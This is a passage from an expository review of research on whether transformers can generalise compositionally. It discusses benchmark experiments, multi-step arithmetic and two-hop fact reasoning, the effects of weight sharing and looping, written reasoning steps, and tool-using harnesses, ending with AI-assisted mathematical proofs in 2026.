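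| "eating a bone", on subjects | 6.2% |
| The same kind of phrase, on objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented constructions | 92.4% |

The tenses are a useful check because they make the sentences more varied without adding a new way to build a noun phrase. Their small effect is well within the variation between runs. None of the versions contains a subject modified by a phrase like "on the table". The network, its size and its attention are the same in every row, so the original near-zero score was not caused by an inability of attention to support the right answer.

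A second experiment compared words and structures. Moisio and colleagues made 120 versions of SCAN of similar size, and in each they held out a verb, a way of building a phrase (such as "opposite", which means turning twice before acting) and a way of ordering three phrases. Each of these appeared in training only once or in one simple form. The versions differed in how many additional invented verbs, phrases and orderings they contained. Accuracy on the matching test was 0% to 3% with little variety and 60% to 90% with a lot. The effect of variety looked much the same for verbs, phrases and orderings, and Moisio and colleagues conclude that structural generalisation is not significantly harder for transformers than lexical generalisation.

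That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Every held-out structure in the SCAN experiment has its own keyword, such as "opposite", so learning a new structure is like learning a new word. Phrases like "the cake on the table" are marked only by three prepositions, which the network already associates with objects. On SLOG, where Moisio and colleagues left out four of the 17 kinds of test, the improvements raised the average from 27.7% to only 47.7%. Accuracy on depth-three nesting in the middle of a sentence rose from almost nothing to around 80%, but accuracy on subjects with a relative clause ("The cat that froze smiled") rose only from 0% to 1.8%. More variety might close these gaps too, since the experiments left out many kinds of English noun phrase, such as "the cat's owner" and "my friend Bob". But Moisio and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that transformers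 would reach a human level.

Still, the finding fits Li and Webb's results and the coffee-shop experiment, where more varied fillers helped networks separate roles from fillers. Moisio and colleagues' results suggest the same holds when the fillers are compounds.

### When a new combination is not really new

Varied training data also make the usual measure of a test's difficulty less reliable. Keysers and colleagues proposed measuring how much the combinations in the test differ from those in training, and found that transformers did worse as this difference grew. In the SCAN experiment, however, adding invented constructions to the training data increased the difference, and accuracy rose. A large difference can therefore reflect either a more demanding test or more varied training data.

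Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found a more basic problem. A new sequence of steps can have the same overall effect as a familiar one. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to six-letter strings, leaving some sequences out of training. Suppose the functions are "sort the letters" and "keep the most frequent letter". Applied to "banana", sorting first gives "aaabnn" and then "a". In the reverse order, the result is "a" at both steps. The two orders give the same final result for any input, so a network that has learned the effect of one can reuse it for the other without composing the functions. Other pairs don't allow this because their order matters. Moving each letter one place along the alphabet and then keeping only the vowels turns "banana" into "cbobob" and then "oo", while the reverse order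 gives "aaa" and then "bbb".

The researchers tested how much such equivalences matter with two sets of tasks. The first used six random substitution tables, each of which replaces every letter with another. No two sequences of tables had the same overall effect. Networks trained only on final answers got none of the new sequences right, even with just two functions. The second set used string functions like those above, which overlap a good deal. For sequences of six functions, the researchers controlled how many of the test sequences had an equivalent in the training data. Accuracy was 4% when none did and 70% when all did.

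Those figures depend on counting even weak overlaps. Two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of random inputs. When the threshold was 95%, the networks scored 84% on sequences that supposedly had no equivalent in training, because many of these sequences still partly overlapped with training sequences. If a benchmark only checks whether a sequence is new, readers could easily mistake a high score like this for composition.

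The effect also appeared in a larger model. Pruthi and colleagues further trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict the output of programs. The model improved substantially on programs that did the same job as some in the training data but were written differently, and only slightly on programs that did new jobs. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. The programs also differed in length and in the libraries they used, so the result is harder to interpret than the one for small networks.

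The network design that scored zero on random tables was nearly perfect when it trained on the intermediate results and wrote them out, as long as the test sequences had the same number of functions as the training sequences. So the networks could apply each function and pass on its result, but they did not learn to do this internally from final answers alone. Too few layers can't fully explain the failure, since a three-layer network failed with only two functions and 12-layer networks showed similar trends. The researchers used only six functions, and given Moisio and colleagues' results, it would be useful to test whether sixty would have made a difference.

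Even when the networks wrote out the steps, their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers made some functions more common at certain places in the training sequences and rarer there in the test. Networks with absolute positions lost more accuracy than those with relative positions, especially on the random tables. A network trained on a function only in third place may have partly tied the function to that place, much as the COGS networks learned that modified nouns come late.

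Whether making a network larger helps probably depends on how well the training data covers the range of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues reported in 2025 that scaling up the data and the model was enough for ordinary networks to generalise to new combinations, provided that this coverage was good enough. COGS lacks such coverage for structures. On that benchmark, a transformer with nearly five times as many parameters as the original averaged 20% accuracy, compared with 35% for the original, though results varied greatly between runs.

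### What a failure can be blamed on

None of these benchmarks compares networks with and without attention. On COGS, a recurrent network scored 32% and the transformer 35%, but Kim and Linzen's recurrent networks also had attention. So did those of Wu and colleagues, whose revised benchmark numbers the variables at random. On that benchmark, the recurrent networks got 13.4% of the modified subjects right and the transformers only 4.5%. Redhardt and colleagues proved that plain feed-forward networks can represent a broad class of compositional tasks, with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of components. Attention is therefore not necessary for every kind of composition, and both COGS networks failed even though they had it.

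Failure on such a test is weak evidence about a network's architecture. The networks that scored 0% on modified subjects may have failed because of the narrow data, the numbering, the notation, or a test whose answer the data did not determine. Success after changing only the data is more informative because it shows that the architecture already allowed the right solution, though another architecture might have found it with less data. The parser's 70.8% on SLOG suggests that built-in structure can greatly reduce the data needed, although its designers had to choose the structures in advance.

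There is also evidence that parts of the architecture other than attention matter. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compared BERT with ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. The networks had to follow a chain of instructions about a triangle, which in effect said that *a* is face up, *b* is *a* turned over, *c* is *b* left as it is, and so on. The statements came in random order, and the network had to give the state of every letter. After training on chains of four, both networks could solve chains of that length, but only ALBERT could go on to the fifth and sixth letters. On those letters, BERT did no better than guessing between the two states.

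The attention patterns of smaller versions, with six layers of one head each, suggest why. In ALBERT, each statement attended mainly to the one before it in the chain, as if the network were repeating a single step. In BERT's later layers, every statement attended to the same token in the first one, which looks like a shortcut for chains of a familiar length. ALBERT uses the same heads in every layer, so what it learns about one step is available for all of them. This eases the earlier worry that a head which retrieves fillers at one level of nesting may be useless at the next. ALBERT's much smaller number of parameters is unlikely to explain the difference, since a BERT with a similar number failed even on chains of the length it had trained on.

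Redman and colleagues then trained the networks on different ways of turning the triangle over, one after another. ALBERT learned each new way faster than the last. BERT's learning sped up less, and one of its four runs failed to learn the later ones. Both networks almost completely forgot the earlier ones unless at least 1% of the old examples stayed in the training data.

Remembering old moves was not enough for the networks to combine them with new ones. A further test used chains that mixed moves the network had met only in separate stages of training. The small ALBERT got the fifth letter right about 35% of the time, a little above chance, and nearly 60% when old examples were mixed into its training. It reached 85% when it had trained on mixed chains from the start, and gradually adding chains that joined old moves to new ones raised it to about the same level. The same training did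 not solve the problem for BERT, apparently because the shortcut from the first stage had become fixed. The networks were small and the researchers did not alter the attention patterns to see whether the answers changed, so the account of the shortcut is still a hypothesis. But BERT and ALBERT compute attention by the same formula, so the difference in what they learned must come from something else.

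## Multi-step reasoning in large language models

Narrow training data can explain many failures of small networks, but large language models have trained on a huge variety of text. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues remarked in 2022 that attention-based networks often fail at structured reasoning, and their evidence came mainly from large language models. The best-known evidence for this remark appeared later, in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023).

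### Problems drawn as graphs

Between January and May 2023, Dziri and colleagues gave language models three kinds of problem:

- multiplying whole numbers with up to five digits each
- logic puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house and what they own
- choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing two neighbours (from 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5)

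They drew each solution as a computation graph, in which the nodes are intermediate values and the edges show which values depend on which. For 7 × 49, the first step is 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6. The next is 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, and putting the 3 after 34 gives 343. The second step needs the carry from the first, so the steps form a chain. Larger problems have longer chains and more values to keep track of.

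Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. GPT-4 usually did better when the prompt contained examples with every step written out, but its accuracy still fell towards zero as the problems got larger.

More training did not fix this. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but did badly on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included the written working. Training it long after accuracy had levelled off, at a cost of about $90,000, did not help either.

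Dziri and colleagues think the models match pieces of a problem to computations from their training data, rather than applying a general rule. To test this, they took each intermediate value in a solution and counted how often the whole computation leading to it had appeared in training. These counts were much higher for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. This is only a correlation, and common computations may also be easier, for example because they involve zeros.

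Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Models often got the last digit of a product right when the rest was wrong, and that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. The model evidently reached those answers partly by some method other than the steps it wrote.

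### How errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also argue that long solutions are bound to fail if each step has some chance of going wrong. If each step fails independently with probability ε, and any error makes the answer wrong, a solution with *n* steps is correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
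| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model that gets 99% of single steps right would solve only 37% of problems with 100 steps. The formal version of this argument allows for a small chance that a wrong step still leads to the right answer by luck, but this chance barely changes the result for problems like multiplication.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to anything that makes occasional errors, including a person working by hand. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that their propositions are not specific to transformers. The argument also assumes that the model doesn't check its work. A model that caught and corrected nine out of ten mistakes would move from the first row of the table to the second, and could solve problems about ten times as long with the same success rate.

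*Faith and Fate* is good evidence that the models of early 2023 were unreliable at long calculations, but much weaker evidence of an inherent limit. It includes no network without attention for comparison.

### When two known facts don't combine

Language models can also fail at much shorter chains. A model may know who Chopin's father was and when Nicolas Chopin was born, but still get the birth date of Chopin's father wrong if it has to answer immediately. Press and colleagues (2023) used the term "compositionality gap" for how often a model knows all the underlying facts but fails to combine them. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gap was considerable in a range of models and did not shrink as models got larger.

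Small models still often fail to combine two facts they know. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) reports a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 pairs of facts. The models knew nearly every fact separately but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions as first phrased. They often stopped after the first step, for example by giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

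Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation such as "wife" or "birthplace". They trained it on every fact individually but excluded 5% of the facts from the two-step questions used in training.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new questions about the practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%. With roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a kind of late improvement that researchers call grokking. Its accuracy on questions made from the facts set aside was still zero after two million steps.

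The network learned to do the first lookup in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. These layers have separate weights, so the network must store a fact twice to use it in both lookups. Storing a second copy doesn't reduce the training loss if no training question uses that fact in the second lookup.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) by varying the two facts separately. In the table, a practised fact is one the network used in two-step questions during training. The looped network runs the same four layers twice instead of having eight different layers.

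| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Not practised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance | 97% |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network failed whenever the second fact was unpractised, but it had no such trouble with the entity that links the two facts. When the researchers copied that entity's vector from a different fact into a question, the trained network could still answer. It therefore represented the entity in much the same way regardless of where it came from, as the first type of composability requires.

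The problem was in the upper layers. The lower layers find the answer to a one-step question, so the upper layers learn only to pass it on. Looping removes this problem because the same weights perform both lookups. It also helped with real facts in ordinary language, where accuracy with an unpractised second fact was 62% to 79%.

Both networks use attention, so attention can't explain why the standard one fails. The other succeeds because it shares weights across layers, which also let ALBERT follow longer chains than BERT.

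### Whether the skill transfers to new facts

He, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026) whether a network that has grokked two-step questions can use facts it learns afterwards. Their networks, which shared weights across layers, learned to combine even the unpractised facts after about a million training steps. The researchers then trained the networks further on 2,000 new facts.

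When the new fact was the first step in the reasoning, the networks could often combine it with an old one immediately. When it was the second step, they failed, even though their middle layers had found the right linking entity, and they needed either another long period of training or many more examples of the new facts in use. Sharing weights evidently gives a network a skill that it can eventually apply to all its facts, but not to every new fact as soon as it learns it.

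He and colleagues also found that grokking was not necessary. When a network practised every fact in both positions, it reached the same solution in less than a third of the time. When it practised the previously unpractised facts only in the second position, its accuracy showed the same late rise, but its middle layers did not reliably contain the linking entity. This network also learned the new facts later but could not combine them with old ones. Networks that show the same late rise in accuracy can therefore use quite different methods.

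Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary English. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The network correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that combined facts, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

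For some of the people, the researchers then added training sentences that combined two facts. Accuracy on two-step questions about these people rose to as much as 76%, but stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. Sentences that always named the friend did not help on their own. The most useful sentences left out the friend's name, as the questions did. Accuracy on three-step questions did not improve, even for the people covered by the added sentences.

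Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on such combinations involving a person before it can reason about that person in this way. But a person's friends and enemies always belonged to the same group as that person, so every question about someone left out of the training combinations also depended on a second fact left out of them. Results from Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model might have correctly answered a question leading from a person who was left out to one who was included.

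All of these experiments tested facts stored in the network's weights. Attention retrieves information from the text a model is processing, so a model's difficulty in using a stored fact twice is weak evidence about what attention can do. Karmim and colleagues cite evidence that models do not have this difficulty when the facts are in the prompt.

### What recent models can do without written steps

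Large models are harder to test, partly because a model may have a shortcut when the facts are real. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" only because her name often appears near that country's in its training data.

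Testing models on invented facts avoids this problem, but may make them look worse than they are. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) reports results on questions about real facts that are unlikely to occur together. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

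| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released in 2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model scored at or near chance. The results for Gemini are slightly uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but the model may occasionally have reasoned without showing it.

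The figures for Claude and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. Without the numbers, Gemini's accuracy was 46% on two steps and 18% on three. Repeating the question helped about as much as adding the numbers. The numbers give the model more positions at which to compute, which may let it look up more facts in parallel. They contain no intermediate results, and they can't give the model more layers, because every token passes through the same layers.

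Claude Opus 4.5 did much better when the prompt contained a table of all the facts needed for each step. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of four-step questions. With the tables, it only had to match names and numbers in the text, a task well suited to attention.

Smaller models can fail at two-step reasoning even when the problem is short. In November 2026, *Physics of Language Models* reported a test with just seven sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three stated that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three people, and the last asked for the birth year of one of the people in the second group. No model with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, reliably beat guessing, which is right a third of the time. The largest transformers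 reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

These results suggest that silent reasoning improves with scale but is still limited to a few steps. Greenblatt tested models released up to late 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

### What changes when a model writes its steps

Once a model writes "Nicolas Chopin", attention can retrieve the name like any other token, and the lower layers can do the second lookup, finding his birthday from the fact they already store. The model therefore does not need a second copy of that fact in its upper layers. Writing out the intermediate answer lets a standard transformer reuse its layers, roughly as looping does inside a network. Proofs about written reasoning confirm that it also makes more steps possible.

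In Balesni, Korbak and Evans's experiments, models accurately answered two-step questions about invented facts when they could write out the steps, but they couldn't combine the same facts without doing so.

Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, studied in detail what written steps contribute. They invented chains of letters in which each letter's value depends on the one before. If B is always A plus 1, for example, then A = 100 gives B = 101. During training, small transformers read only short pieces of a chain, mixed with irrelevant letters. In the test, they had to write out complete chains of 5, 10 or 15 letters.

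With no example in the prompt, the networks almost never wrote the letters in the right order. But when the letters so far were right, they calculated the next value almost perfectly. One example of a complete chain with different values usually corrected the order, and the networks then got many whole chains right. Induction heads copied the order from the example, and other heads found the earlier value needed for each new one.

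The networks therefore combined pieces of knowledge that had never appeared together in training, but only when the example supplied the plan and the pieces were at least about 30% as long as the complete chain. Yin and Wang report that the networks needed at least two layers with two heads each, and that feed-forward networks without attention struggled to find the relevant values among the irrelevant ones. This is rare direct evidence that attention helps with composition when the needed information could be in many places.

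Written steps do not guarantee success, since Dziri and colleagues' GPT-3 learned to write out its working and still failed on larger problems.

Models may also be able to get some of the benefit of written reasoning steps without writing them out. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (February 2026) describes a method that trains a model's intermediate internal states directly. On two-step questions, it was about as accurate as writing out the steps and took less time. The two approaches can also be combined. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to reliably take two steps internally for each one it wrote could reason twice as deeply in the same amount of text.

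### Repeating one step on nested expressions

Unlike looking up one fact after another, evaluating a formula requires a model to handle nested structure. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed a very small looped transformer to evaluate formulas. The version for true-or-false formulas has 280 parameters.

To evaluate ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), where 1 means true and 0 means false, the network counts brackets on the first pass to find the most deeply nested parts, (1 or 0) and (not 0). Attention gathers the contents of each part at its operator, and a feed-forward network computes the value, which is 1 in both cases. The formula is now (1 and 1), and a second pass reduces it to 1. The network stops when no brackets are left.

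Ito and colleagues proved that with suitable weights, this method is correct at any depth, then tested whether a network could learn such weights. They trained ten networks from random weights on formulas with one or two levels of nesting, and tested them on formulas with 3 to 30 levels. They did the same for arithmetic and for list operations, such as finding the largest number. In each task, at least nine of the ten networks learned the training examples, and those networks made no errors in the tests.

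Looping alone was not enough for this. Ordinary looped transformers learned the true-or-false formulas with up to two levels almost perfectly, but with three levels their accuracy was only 50% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. On the other two tasks, most did not even learn the training examples. The special network did better because its design specified which part of the expression to work on next. It also used all-or-nothing masks and no softmax, so its success does not extend to standard attention.

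This is strong evidence that a network with a form of attention can apply one learned step at any level of nesting, which comes close to the second type of composability. But the network needs brackets to mark the whole structure, whereas a reader has to infer the structure of "the keeper saw the python attack the alligator".

The network also never has to keep roles apart. Attention adds up the contents of each bracket without regard to order, which works because "1 or 0" has the same value as "0 or 1". The same method would not distinguish the python attacking the alligator from the alligator attacking the python. The network never has to preserve a compound either, because once it has evaluated a part, it keeps only the value.

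### Composition outside the network

Another way to handle large structures is to store them in ordinary software. A harness is the program around a language model that selects the text the model receives and runs any tools it calls. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied the effects of training models inside different harnesses.

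Their preferred design keeps a long text outside the model. The model writes code to inspect the text, and that code can call the model again on small pieces of it. For example, to count how many questions in a long list belong to each category, the model can write a loop that sends a few questions at a time to copies of itself and adds up their answers. If the list is eight times as long, the loop runs more times, but each copy still receives a short, familiar problem.

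The researchers trained models on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With this harness, performance on the long tasks rose roughly in step with that on the short ones. The same model without a harness also improved on the short tasks, but gained less on the long ones. Learning in the harness also carried over to different subjects that required the same strategy.

A test with chained tasks shows how much the harness affects performance. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab selected 87 tasks that their trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.5% of the time. They then had it attempt four in a row, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks were independent, the model should have solved all four about 0.975⁴ = 90% of the time. It did so only 55.2% of the time, apparently because text left over from earlier tasks interfered with later ones.

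They then trained the model to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, and its success rate rose to 77.5%. Merely suggesting this strategy in the prompt lowered the rate to 47.2%, so the model needed training to use it.

People and other models also supplied some of the structure. Training on the short tasks raised the 27-billion-parameter model's average score on eight harder benchmarks by only 2.4 points. A gain of 12.4 points came from exercises that a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed around ways of breaking down those particular kinds of task.

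In this arrangement, variables in the code record which result belongs to which part of the problem. The network writes the code and solves the small pieces, but it doesn't have to hold the whole structure in its vectors. The researchers describe this as composition in text rather than inside the network, and say that language models on their own are still unreliable at composition.

### Reasoning in late 2026

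Systems built on large language models proved several major open conjectures in 2026, so it is no longer generally true that attention-based networks fail at structured reasoning. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that it had published the proof, along with a version for the proof checker Lean.

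A long proof is a demanding case of composition because its definitions contain other definitions and its earlier results become single steps in later arguments. Following it requires tracking which object plays which role at every stage. A system that can produce such a proof can evidently build new compounds and reuse them.

But attention is only one part of the system that produced the proof. Such a system can write down intermediate results instead of holding them in its vectors, search through many attempts, run programs, and use a proof checker to reject steps that don't follow. With these tools combined, the argument about accumulating errors fails. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and a checker can recognise it, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one success.

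Success of this kind therefore shows that attention does not prevent structured reasoning, but measuring how much attention contributes would require a comparison with a network that lacks it. Failures on two-step questions answered without writing out the intermediate step are just as hard to attribute to attention, because running the same layers twice removed most of them while leaving attention in place.
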